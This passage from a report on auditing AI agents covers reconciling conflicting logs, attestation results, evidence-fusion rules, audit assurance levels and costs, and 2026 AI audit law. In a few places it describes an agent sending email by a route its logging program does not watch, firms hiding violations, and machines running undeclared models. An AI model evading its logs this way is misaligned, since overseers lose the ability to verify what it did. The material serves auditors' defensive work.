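The auditor should start by checking that both records concern the same action, period and version of the rule. A gateway that retries a failed delivery may log one email twice. An email sent at 23:30 UTC on 31 March is dated 1 April in a log that uses Paris time. Reference numbers can also be misleading. In a test with another company's agent software, Abak did not assume that the number of an approval request also identified the instruction that followed it.

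The next step is to distinguish missing entries from contradictory ones. If the agent's log has no entry for an email, that comes close to a statement that the agent didn't send it only if the log's writer has declared that the log covers every email sent by any route. An entry in the agent's log is contradictory if, for example, it records that the gateway rejected an email that the gateway's log shows as delivered.

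The auditor should next check the signing keys and the freshness of any hardware measurement. These checks should be run on both records, not just the inconvenient one. The auditor should exclude a record that fails from the comparison but keep it, since a log signed with a stolen key may be evidence of a break-in.

If the conflict remains, the auditor looks for a third record from someone who controls neither of the others. For the fourth email, this could be the log of the recipient's mail server or the model provider's copy of the agent's requests. The auditor should write down beforehand what each possible result would mean. Otherwise, it is easy to keep searching until a record supports the conclusion someone wants.

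The auditor should wait until then to decide, abstain or open an investigation. Suppose two logs give different press addresses for an email, and a complete grant log has no grant for either. The email broke P-7 whichever address is right, so the auditor can report a violation. If the remaining explanations led to different verdicts, the auditor would abstain and report the email as undecidable. An investigation is justified when the conflict suggests that someone has altered a record or lost control of a machine, even if the verdict on the claim is already clear.

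Han's method is stricter. An integrity check looks for records that contradict one another, and if it finds any, the result is "measurement invalid", with no verdict on the rule. This is a sensible default for software, which may not be able to determine whether a contradiction matters.

### AIREP's five states

AIREP, Abak's format for records of AI decisions, includes a program that compares records and reports how they relate. It treats a decision, the instruction that carries it out, the execution and the observed effect as four separate events. Proof that one happened is not proof that the next did. Every check ends in one of five states:

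| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The check holds for the records supplied | The email that the server authorised has the same hash as the email that the agent sent |
| Failure | The check ran and failed, or a record explicitly reports a failure | The two hashes differ |
| Missing | A necessary record is not in the set | Nothing shows that the mail program received the instruction |
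| Not evaluated | Something that the check depends on is invalid or unclear | The decision record failed its own hash check |
| Indeterminate | The records do not settle on one outcome | One record reports that the email went out, another that sending failed, and nothing shows whether these were separate attempts |

The overall result is a failure if any check failed. If none failed but at least one ended in one of the last three states, the overall result is "incomplete". The program keeps every individual result, so a reader can see which checks caused the overall one.

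A failure in this sense is not always a violation. For example, an explicit report that an email's delivery failed counts as a failure, but an email that never left the firm cannot have broken P-7.

AIREP also leaves a reference ambiguous when two records have the same identifier, rather than using their order to choose between them. A carelessly written program might keep whichever record it read last, so anyone who assembled the file could choose the outcome by arranging the records. Similarly, AIREP rejects any record in which a field name appears twice. Some programs would keep the first value and others the last, so two honest verifiers could read different recipients from the same validly signed record.

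The comparison covers only the records supplied, so AIREP marks total coverage as not evaluated when nobody has supplied a list of the systems an instruction was meant to reach.

### Authorised, but on the wrong machine

A log can conflict with the hardware underneath it. Sokolov proposes reporting such conflicts as two verdicts, one on whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and one on whether the machine is attested, contested or expired. All nine combinations are possible, but Sokolov's simulated trial produced only the three in which the action was authorised.

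Sokolov finds the combination "authorised, contested" the most interesting. Suppose the log shows a valid approval for an email, with the right recipient and attachment, so nothing looks wrong from the log alone. But the signed hardware measurement shows that the machine had loaded a different model from the one the firm declared.

A contested result is much more informative than an expired one because it indicates a discrepancy, while expired evidence only leaves the machine's present state unknown. A single score for the whole action would hide this difference.

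The cause may still be innocent, since perhaps the firm installed a new version of the model and nobody updated the reference value. The auditor can compare the measurement with the fingerprints of other published versions. If it matches one, the firm probably has poor change control. If it matches none of them, someone should take the machine out of service and find out what was running on it.

Meanwhile, the auditor has to work out which findings depend on that machine. P-7 does not specify a model, so the email may still comply if the authorisation server holds the grant and the gateway recorded the delivery, because neither record came from the contested machine. Findings that rest only on the agent's log, and any claim about which model the firm used, are no longer supported.

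### When verifiers disagree

The Internet Engineering Task Force is working on standard ways to report such results. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines eight aspects of a machine that a verifier can judge, including its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each judgement falls into one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none. The verifier must look for contraindicated findings first, then warnings, then affirming ones, so if a good and a bad finding both apply to the same aspect, it reports the bad one. A relying party should treat "insufficient evidence" as if the verifier had made no claim.

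*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) adds an overall status, which can be no better than the worst individual result. In one example, a machine has genuine hardware and a recognised identity but unauthorised code in memory, so its overall status is contraindicated. The message can also include the raw evidence, so that an auditor can repeat the appraisal later.

This rule handles bad findings well, but it can hide missing ones. In another example from the same draft, a machine has two parts, the underlying platform and the workload running on it. Both have the status "affirming", although the verifier has checked only the workload's identity and may have no reference values for its programs. The draft leaves the relying party to complete the appraisal. For an AI agent, the workload would include the model and the logging program, the parts an auditor cares about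 most. A buyer should therefore ask for the individual results and look for gaps. AIREP's overall result would be "incomplete" if a required check were missing.

A server may contain processors from several manufacturers, and a single verifier may not have the information needed to check them all. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements. In one, a lead verifier sends each piece of evidence to a specialist verifier and combines the results under its own policy. In the other, the evidence passes along a chain of verifiers, each of which appraises the part it is equipped to check. The draft does not cover what to do when two verifiers give conflicting results for the same evidence.

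*Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture*, an earlier draft by Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024), does address disagreement between verifiers. Verifiers may disagree because they have different reference values or policies, or because an attacker controls one of them. A dishonest operator can exploit this by sending its evidence to two verifiers and forwarding only the favourable result. To prevent this, the draft develops an arrangement in which the relying party collects the evidence itself and sends it to every verifier.

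Zhang and colleagues mention majority voting as one way to combine the answers when all the verifiers follow the same standard. They also suggest that a directory of verifiers should lower the reputation of those in the minority. This could penalize a verifier for a correct answer. After someone discovers a flaw in a widely used program, the first verifier to update its reference values will correctly reject the program while the others still accept it. A lone dissent is therefore a reason to compare the verifiers' reference values before counting votes.

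### Should the higher-level record win?

A record's assurance level describes how well it resists certain kinds of tampering. Many conflicts between records have nothing to do with tampering, so the record with the higher level is not always the one to trust.

Suppose the firm has upgraded the agent's log to grade 3, with attested hardware and outside witnesses. The gateway's log is still grade 1, but the gateway now records which program sent each email. On 20 March it logs an email with an attachment, sent by the agent's program to a competitor. The agent's log has no such entry. The grant log, also grade 1, is complete and contains no grant for the email.

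If the auditor accepted the higher-level record, they would conclude that the agent never sent the email, which would almost certainly be a mistake. The gateway's record is wrong only if it shows a delivery that never happened, names the wrong program, or was forged. More likely, the agent used a route that its logging program did not monitor, in which case nothing in the grade 3 log is false. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which describes one such tamper-evident log, explicitly states that completeness is not a goal.

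The low-level record should therefore take precedence over the high-level one, and the March claim is contradicted if the auditor accepts the gateway's entry as accurate. An auditor who fears forgery can ask the competitor's mail provider for a third record before accusing anyone, but even an unconfirmed entry rules out the verdict "supported".

A record with a higher assurance level doesn't always prove a conflicting record wrong. If the agent's log and the gateway's log give different hashes for the same attachment, both may be right, because a virus scanner between them may have changed the file.

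The rule matters when two copies of the same record differ. If the identity team's export of the grant log has one fewer entry than a copy that outside witnesses signed in March, the auditor should rely on the witnessed copy, because someone could have edited the export since then.

### How often does the log leave things out?

Resolving the conflict in state E depends on how likely the log is to omit an email that the agent sent. Suppose that 90% of the emails from the shared account come from the agent and the rest from employees. Before the auditor opens the agent's log, the odds that the agent sent the fourth email are 9 to 1. The log has no entry for that email, which is certain if an employee sent it but possible only through an omission if the agent did.

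By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies the odds by the chance that the log omits an email the agent sent:

| Chance of omission | Probability that the agent sent the fourth email |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 81.8% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The missing entry nearly clears the agent if the log is very reliable, but it isn't evidence either way if the log always misses this kind of email.

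The auditor could estimate the log's omission rate by counting how many of the agent's known emails from earlier months are missing from it. But that rate applies to ordinary emails. If the agent or its team hides violations, or if the email took an unmonitored route, the chance that the log omits the email is close to 100%, however complete the rest of the log is.

Experiments on agent logs do not provide a general rate of faults either. Dai and colleagues found that a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted faults, but this measures only how well the chain detects faults.

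### Two doctors and a tumour

Dempster's rule is a formula for combining uncertain evidence from two sources. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers, and it may assign some to a group of answers, such as "A or B". The rule multiplies every belief of one source by every belief of the other. If two beliefs have answers in common, their product counts towards those answers. The rule discards the products of beliefs with no answer in common and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

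*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) gives the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. In one version of the example, the first assigns a belief of 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. They agree only on the tumour, so the rule multiplies their beliefs in it and gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It discards the other 0.99 as conflict and scales the 0.01 up to 1. The tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given it one chance in a million.

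An audit could go wrong in the same way. If one investigator is nearly sure that the agent sent the email, another is nearly sure that an employee did, and both leave a small chance that an outside thief did, the rule makes it certain that the thief sent it.

Defenders of the rule reply that its inputs were wrong. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis zero belief, which rules it out completely. If both doctors are entirely reliable, a tumour is the only possibility left. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) also points out that the rule assumes reliable sources, and describes discounting each source for unreliability before combining them. The table compares this approach with Dempster's rule and two alternatives, Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule. The results for the first three rules come from *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution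 rule for information fusion*, and the last column discounts each doctor by 10%.

| Belief in | Dempster | Yager | Dubois and Prade | Dempster after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Meningitis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
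| Any of the three | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.05 |

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, while Dubois and Prade's rule keeps the information that one of the doctors is probably right. A small doubt about each doctor is enough to remove the absurd certainty.

Another common defence is that users should check the amount of conflict before trusting the result. This would catch Zadeh's example, but *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case in which one doctor's opinion has no effect, whether the conflict is high or low. Suppose one doctor assigns 0.7 to meningitis and 0.3 to "meningitis or concussion", while the other assigns some belief to a tumour and the rest to "any of the three". The combined result always equals the first doctor's opinion, even if the second is 90% sure of a tumour.

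In Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, an opinion about a statement consists of three numbers, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against, these are usually r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2). A reviewer who checks eight approvals and finds them all genuine has belief 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. If another reviewer finds eight false approvals, pooling their observations gives belief 0.44, disbelief 0.44 and uncertainty 0.11.

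The uncertainty has fallen even though the reviewers reached opposite conclusions, because it measures how little evidence there is, not how much it conflicts. A report that gave only the uncertainty would make this dispute look nearly settled.

For most audits, the Bayesian calculation is the most useful of these methods because it identifies a quantity that someone can measure. Whichever method an auditor uses, the report should show the original records and how much they conflict beside any combined figure.

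### How other fields handle it

*AS 1105*, a financial auditing standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, covers evidence from one source that is inconsistent with evidence from another. The auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the inconsistency and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. By the same rule, if the gateway's log turns out to have missed one email, the auditor must look again at every finding that relied on the log being complete.

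The public logs of website certificates provide a precedent for handling split views. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the real site, and outsiders watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. A log's operator periodically signs the log's state, and anyone with two signed states can demand proof that the later one extends the earlier. If no such proof exists, the two signatures are evidence that the log has failed, and nobody has to decide which view was true.

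A log can fail even when its operator is honest. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware error, corrupted a certificate log called Yeti 2022, which then had to stop accepting new certificates.

Independent rebuilders of software compile the same source code and check whether they get identical packages. A mismatch often has a harmless cause, such as a build date inside the file or a different folder name. The rebuilders therefore compare the files to find the difference, remove its cause and build again, rather than accept the majority result. Once the harmless causes are gone, the next mismatch is a much stronger sign of tampering. A firm could treat its logs the same way by fixing clock errors and missing identifiers as they turn up.

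### Who decides, and what to publish meanwhile

The verifier should decide what the records establish, using the decision rule the parties agreed on beforehand. The relying party should decide how to respond, such as by suspending the agent or accepting the risk. The operator can supply records and explanations but should not choose which record counts. If the operator picked the auditor, the contract should require serious conflicts between records to go to someone the operator did not pick, such as a regulator or a second auditor named in advance.

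Disagreements are harder to resolve when the records belong to several companies, none of which will show the others everything it has. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties with partial records can reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete set.

Before anyone investigates, the auditor should copy the conflicting records and have an outside witness sign their hashes, because whoever caused the conflict may try to alter the records to hide it. If the firm has already published a favourable verdict, it should suspend that verdict immediately. The public notice should name the claim, mark it as undecidable, describe which records conflict and which record would resolve the conflict, and set a date for the next update. It should not name a suspect, and it can leave out details that would help an attacker.

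Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show whether a firm broke its rule. Treating these cases as violations would punish firms for events that may never have happened. But if an undecidable verdict carries no penalty, a firm that has broken its rule is better off losing the log than keeping it. A contract can avoid both problems by setting a separate penalty for failing to keep the records that the claim depends on.

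## Deciding which level to require

A penalty for missing records works only if someone has decided beforehand which records the firm must keep and how well it must protect them. The relying party usually sets these requirements, as a buyer does in a contract, an insurer in a policy, or a legislature in a statute. Requiring the highest level everywhere would waste money, and it isn't yet possible for AI companies because nobody has carried out an audit at either of the top two AALs.

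### Harm, deception, cost and change

The relying party should first ask what harm would follow if people believed a favourable report that was wrong. That depends on what they do with the report as well as on how dangerous the system is. An audit error could expose every patient's records if a hospital gave an agent access to them because the audit went well, but the same error would do little harm if nobody acted on the audit. Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels where audit errors would be less severe and more assurance would cost more than it is worth.

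The evidence required depends on the audited party's incentive to deceive. A firm whose agent sends out newsletters gains almost nothing by falsifying its log, so its customers mostly need protection against bugs and carelessness. But a firm that would lose its biggest contract over a single violation has a reason to hide violations, so its customers need records the firm could not have rewritten and an auditor who checks its claims independently.

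Some improvements in evidence cost much less than others. A customer can save a copy of the log every month for almost nothing, and Firm B gained a second writer by using an outside email provider. Attested GPUs slow a well-configured system by only a few percent. The main expense is expert time, especially the months that auditors spend inside a company. Before paying for a deeper audit, a relying party should therefore check whether a cheap record would settle the claim.

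How long any level lasts depends on how fast the system changes. To guard against configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the configuration continuously with software. For an agent that changes every week, a modest check after each change may be more useful than one thorough audit a year. The requirement should also state which changes end the level, such as a new model, a new tool or a relaxed filter.

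### When a deeper audit pays for itself

An AAL-1 audit costs about $450,000, taking the middle of Brundage and colleagues' range, and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. Suppose the deeper audit lowers the chance of missing a serious violation by 10 percentage points. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much more an AAL-2 audit catches. The extra $550,000 is worth paying if it is less than a tenth of the loss from a missed violation, so the break-even loss is

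$550,000 / 0.10 = $5.5 million.

The table shows how the break-even loss changes with the assumed reduction and the price of the cheaper audit. The deeper audit costs $1 million in every case.

| Reduction in the chance of a miss | AAL-1 at $300,000 | AAL-1 at $450,000 | AAL-1 at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $70 million | $55 million | $40 million |
| 5 points | $14 million | $11 million | $8 million |
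| 10 points | $7 million | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| 20 points | $3.5 million | $2.75 million | $2 million |

A "miss" here means that a violation exists and the audit overlooks it. If one company in five has a serious violation, and the deeper audit catches 10 more out of every 100 such violations, the chance of a miss falls by 2 percentage points, and the break-even loss is $27.5 million. If the findings also hold for only three months while people rely on them for a year, the deeper audit prevents about a quarter as much loss, and the break-even loss rises to $110 million. The calculation assumes that someone acts on what the auditor finds, and it leaves out the cost of false alarms.

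Deception can change which level is worth paying for. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so if it hides its violations, an AAL-2 audit might gain only 1 point over AAL-1. Its break-even loss would then be $55 million. Suppose an AAL-3 audit costs $3 million and gains 20 points over AAL-1, because it should detect most concealment. Its break-even loss would be $12.75 million. These inputs are guesses too, but they illustrate why a relying party that expects deception might do better to skip AAL-2, once auditors can deliver AAL-3.

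The company should not be the only one making this calculation, because it usually pays for the audit while customers and third parties may bear most of the loss. Under the 10-point assumption, a company that expected to lose $2 million from a violation would choose the cheaper audit even if the public stood to lose $50 million.

### What the law asks for in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly decided who should check AI companies without deciding how good the evidence must be. None of the rules and commitments in the table appears to name an assurance level.

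| Rule or commitment | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The provider | The provider itself | None |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems (from December 2027) | The provider | The provider or a notified body | None |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products (from August 2028) | The provider | Whoever the product's own law requires | None |
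| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer | State bodies | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor, every year | None reported |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | The developer, by giving access to its model | National security agencies | None, but a classified threshold for the model's abilities |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Outside auditors or evaluators | None |
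| UK assurance roadmap | Nobody is under a duty | Assurance firms, if a company hires one | None |

A law can specify the required level. The EU's rules for very large online platforms and search engines, which now cover ChatGPT's search function, require reasonable assurance.

### The EU: internal control or a notified body

Under the AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market, called the provider, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two ways to do this. With internal control, the provider checks its own system. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for this work, assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

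Most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, require only internal control. Providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but only if they have fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must use a notified body. The Commission can extend the notified body requirement to the other uses after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

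Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal control a 1 and assessment by a notified body a 3 on their principal axis, which concerns who controls the auditor. The 3 seems too high, because their scale reserves it for auditors whom a third party appoints and pays, and Article 43 lets the provider choose any notified body. The score fits better when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, because a public authority then replaces the notified body. Neither method includes rules about shared AI components or the quality of records.

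The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. An agent could therefore go through many small updates, which is how configuration drift usually happens, without a new assessment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the logging duty in the European Commission's *Article 12* doesn't require tamper-evidence, so a log like Firm A's might satisfy it. They recommend an evidence grade of at least 2, which would mean signed logs with outside witnesses.

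These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay mainly to late standards and to national governments' slow progress in setting up the bodies that will supervise and assess providers. It also makes clear that a manufacturer need not bring in a third party merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law governing the product allows a self-check, the manufacturer can use it, provided it applies standards or specifications that also cover all the AI requirements.

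The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. If the others aren't ready by December 2027 and the Commission issues no common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. The delay would then lead to stricter checking than legislators probably expected.

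### American states

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most capable models. Under the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

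These laws also limit what a compliance audit would cover. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harms such as addiction to AI, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant without examining those harms.

Illinois goes further by making outside audits compulsory. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the bill's wording, mentions no minimum assurance level. An audit based on three weeks of testing through an API and one based on six months inside the company might therefore both satisfy the requirement.

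Other states have started with the auditors. California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on auditor standards, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bans unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 requires a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California's working groups could define assurance levels before any audit law refers to them, which would be easier than adding levels to audits already under way.

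### The federal government and the White House accord

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, creates a voluntary federal process for models with advanced hacking abilities. National security agencies are developing a classified test. If a model passes the test's threshold, participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The test measures what the model can do but doesn't grade the evidence for that judgement.

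The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. This proposal would score well on who controls the auditor, because the developers don't fund these centres, but it would take more time and money.

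On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which large AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outsiders assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply with the accord through very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

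### The United Kingdom

Britain has tried to build a market for AI assurance before requiring anyone to use it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up only a small part of that market. The roadmap aims to remove barriers to their growth but doesn't oblige companies to hire them.

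Public bodies also have a risk management toolkit, issued in September 2026. It is a self-assessment that lists testing by people outside the project team and keeping logs as ways to reduce risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a team could record both as done, and lower its risk score, even if the testers relied on the same AI model as the system under test and the operator could rewrite the logs. They suggest writing the three grades beside each of these entries, which would take very little time once the team had worked them out.

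### How high to set the floor

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They decline to assign levels more precisely because the choice depends on too many factors.

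Others doubt that anyone is ready to make audits compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge. Evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. Government capacity is also limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation, verification and compliance.

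Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Desai favours outside assessment but warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford it.

The cost objection is weaker against Brundage and colleagues' floor than against a rule for all AI developers, because their floor applies only near the frontier. But a small company can still build a frontier model, and $450,000 might be a large part of its budget. A regulator could share the cost or accept a narrower audit where the possible loss is small.

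The readiness objection is strongest against laws that fix particular tests, since a weak test could stay in the statute for years. According to the Carnegie report, acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed. Even before tests mature, a law could require every audit report to state its level, what access the auditor had and what the auditor left out. Legislators could then see what audits at each level find before making a level compulsory.

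AAL-1 looks adequate only as a starting point for the most advanced developers. It would miss undisclosed models and deliberate concealment, and these companies have strong commercial reasons to present their models as safe. A missed violation at one of them could plausibly cost far more than $5.5 million. The main obstacle to AAL-2 is that no audit has clearly reached it, so a requirement should allow enough time for auditors to hire staff and agree on access.

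### When a fixed minimum picks the worse audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimums for their three axes: the auditor's principal, the shared substrate and the evidence. The minimum grades are 1, 1 and 1 for a low-risk system, 2, 2 and 2 for a high-risk system, and 3, 2 and 3 for a safety-critical system. In their model, such minimums can fail to work as intended. The last column gives the modelled chance of catching and reporting the hardest of the four faults in the procurement example.

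| Audit | Grades | Meets the high-risk minimum? | Hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm using the company's own model family, with witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | No | 8.9% |
| Outside firm using another vendor's model, with witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | Yes | 45.8% |
| Internal team using several vendors' models and fixed rules, with attested records | 1, 3, 3 | No | 51.6% |
| Outside firm using several vendors' models and fixed rules, with witnessed logs | 2, 3, 2 | Yes | 77.3% |

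The internal team fails the minimum because it belongs to the company, yet it outperforms the outside firm that meets the minimum exactly. The team reports less of what it finds, but it notices about 86% of the hardest faults, while the outside firm notices only 50.9%. The safety-critical minimum can also exclude the better audit. An audit that just meets it would score 50.9%, but the audit in the last row fails it despite scoring 77.3%.

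The ranking depends on the chosen inputs. If the internal team reported less than about 53% of what it found, instead of the assumed 60%, it would fall behind the outside firm. It would also fall behind, at 30.6%, if the extra models and fixed rules gave no advantage on faults that the rules don't address. Across the whole scheme, Ghanem and Al-Bander compared every pair of audits with different overall grades and found that the higher-graded audit did worse in only 5.4% of pairs.

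A regulator may also have good reasons to insist on an outside auditor. It can check who pays an auditor by reading a contract, but it can't easily check whether an internal team reports everything it finds.

Requiring only that the auditor come from outside is riskier. That rule would accept the audit in the first row, at 8.9%, and reject the internal team, which does better even at 30.6%. The White House accord leaves this possibility open, as does New York City's Local Law 144, which has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the law's definition of independence covers only who controls the auditor.

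A fixed minimum makes most sense for an axis where high grades on the other axes can't make up for a low one. Evidence is the clearest case in the model. If an audit has a grade of 1 on every axis, raising the auditor's independence or the substrate grade to 3 still leaves the hardest fault undetected, but raising the evidence grade to 2 or 3 increases detection to 17.4%. The right minimum also depends on the threat. If the company might fabricate records before sealing them, only grade 3 evidence helps, and an audit at the high-risk minimum would never detect the fabrication.

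For the other two axes, a regulator could set a default and let a company propose a different combination that performs at least as well on planted faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander plan to set their thresholds with a fault-injection study of this kind, and until then they treat the current minimums as placeholders.

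## Why the lowest level becomes the norm, and what prevents it

When the minimum is fixed, a company knows how little it can do and still pass. If nearly every company stops there, the higher levels have almost no effect in practice. But clustering at the lowest level isn't always a failure, because many buyers face only the threats that level covers.

### Where certificates cluster

FIPS 140 looks at first like a scheme that has sunk to its minimum. The sec-certs register lists 20 certificates dated 9 to 30 October 2026, of which 13 are at Level 1. The module types in NIST's own list explain most of this:

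| Level | Certificates | Type of module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 software, 3 wholly or partly firmware, 4 hardware |
| 2 | 5 | All hardware |
| 3 | 2 | All hardware |
| 4 | 0 | None |

The levels differ most in physical protection, and a software library has no casing to protect. Seven of the 11 hardware modules went above Level 1. Three weeks is a small sample, but Level 4 has been rare for a long time. *SpaceTEE* (Winetraub, 2017), a proposal to put secure computers into orbit where thieves can't reach them, reports that only 13 of 332 modules met the Level 4 physical security requirements.

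Level 1 is a sensible choice for a company whose servers are in a guarded building and whose customers trust its staff. It would be a poor choice for Firm B's log-signing key, which an employee might copy.

Common Criteria certificates do not cluster at the bottom at all. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, compiled by a Spanish testing laboratory, gives these figures:

| Certificate | Share, 2020–2024 | Share, 2024 | Products, 2024 |
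|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 20% | 13% | 48 |
| EAL4 to EAL7 | 48% | 49% | 186 |
| Protection profile without an EAL | 32% | 39% | 148 |

This is surprising, because in 2014 governments removed much of the reward for a high level. Until then, the countries in the scheme's recognition arrangement accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. They now treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2, unless the product follows a collaborative protection profile, which an international group writes with the governments' endorsement (Common Criteria, *Certified Products*, 2024). A French EAL6 certificate for a product without such a profile therefore counts as EAL2 in Canada.

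Even so, EAL5 and EAL6 made up about a third of certificates in 2024, compared with 27% over the five years. Security chips explain much of this, since 80 of the products certified in 2024 followed the standard profile for them. These chips go into passports and bank cards, which a thief can take home and attack for months, so their buyers have a specific reason to ask for more than the minimum.

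All 73 American certificates in 2024 were for protection profiles, because the United States has dropped EALs. Makers certified there can't choose an easier level, but they also can't use the certificate to show that they did more than the profile requires. This works as long as somebody keeps the profiles up to date.

SLSA comes closest to a real failure. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found signed attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four large software registries. Adoption is much higher among active projects. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that regularly release new versions and found provenance for at least one release in 43% of those on npm and 40% of those on PyPI, the main Python registry.

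A hobby project that nobody depends on can reasonably do without provenance, but companies that receive provenance records and ignore them have less excuse. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reports that producing attestations and provenance was among the least adopted security tasks, even though US rules are making it mandatory. Its interviews suggested that customers were not yet using the records, and that companies may still see the work as a compliance checkbox. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 1,500 online issues and discussions about SLSA, which identified poor tools, unclear specifications and inertia as obstacles to adoption. Better tools would make it easier to move from L1 to L3, but a publisher still gains little from the move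 if no customer looks at the level.

### Defence contractors who scored themselves

Since late 2020, many American defence contractors have had to report a score, from −203 to 110, for how well they meet 110 security requirements. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The company corrected the score only in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the US Department of Justice, which announced a $4.6 million settlement in March 2025.

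The Department of Defense responded to such scores with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles. The last column shows how many companies the department estimated, in its 2024 rule, would need each kind of assessment.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year | About 139,000 (63%) |
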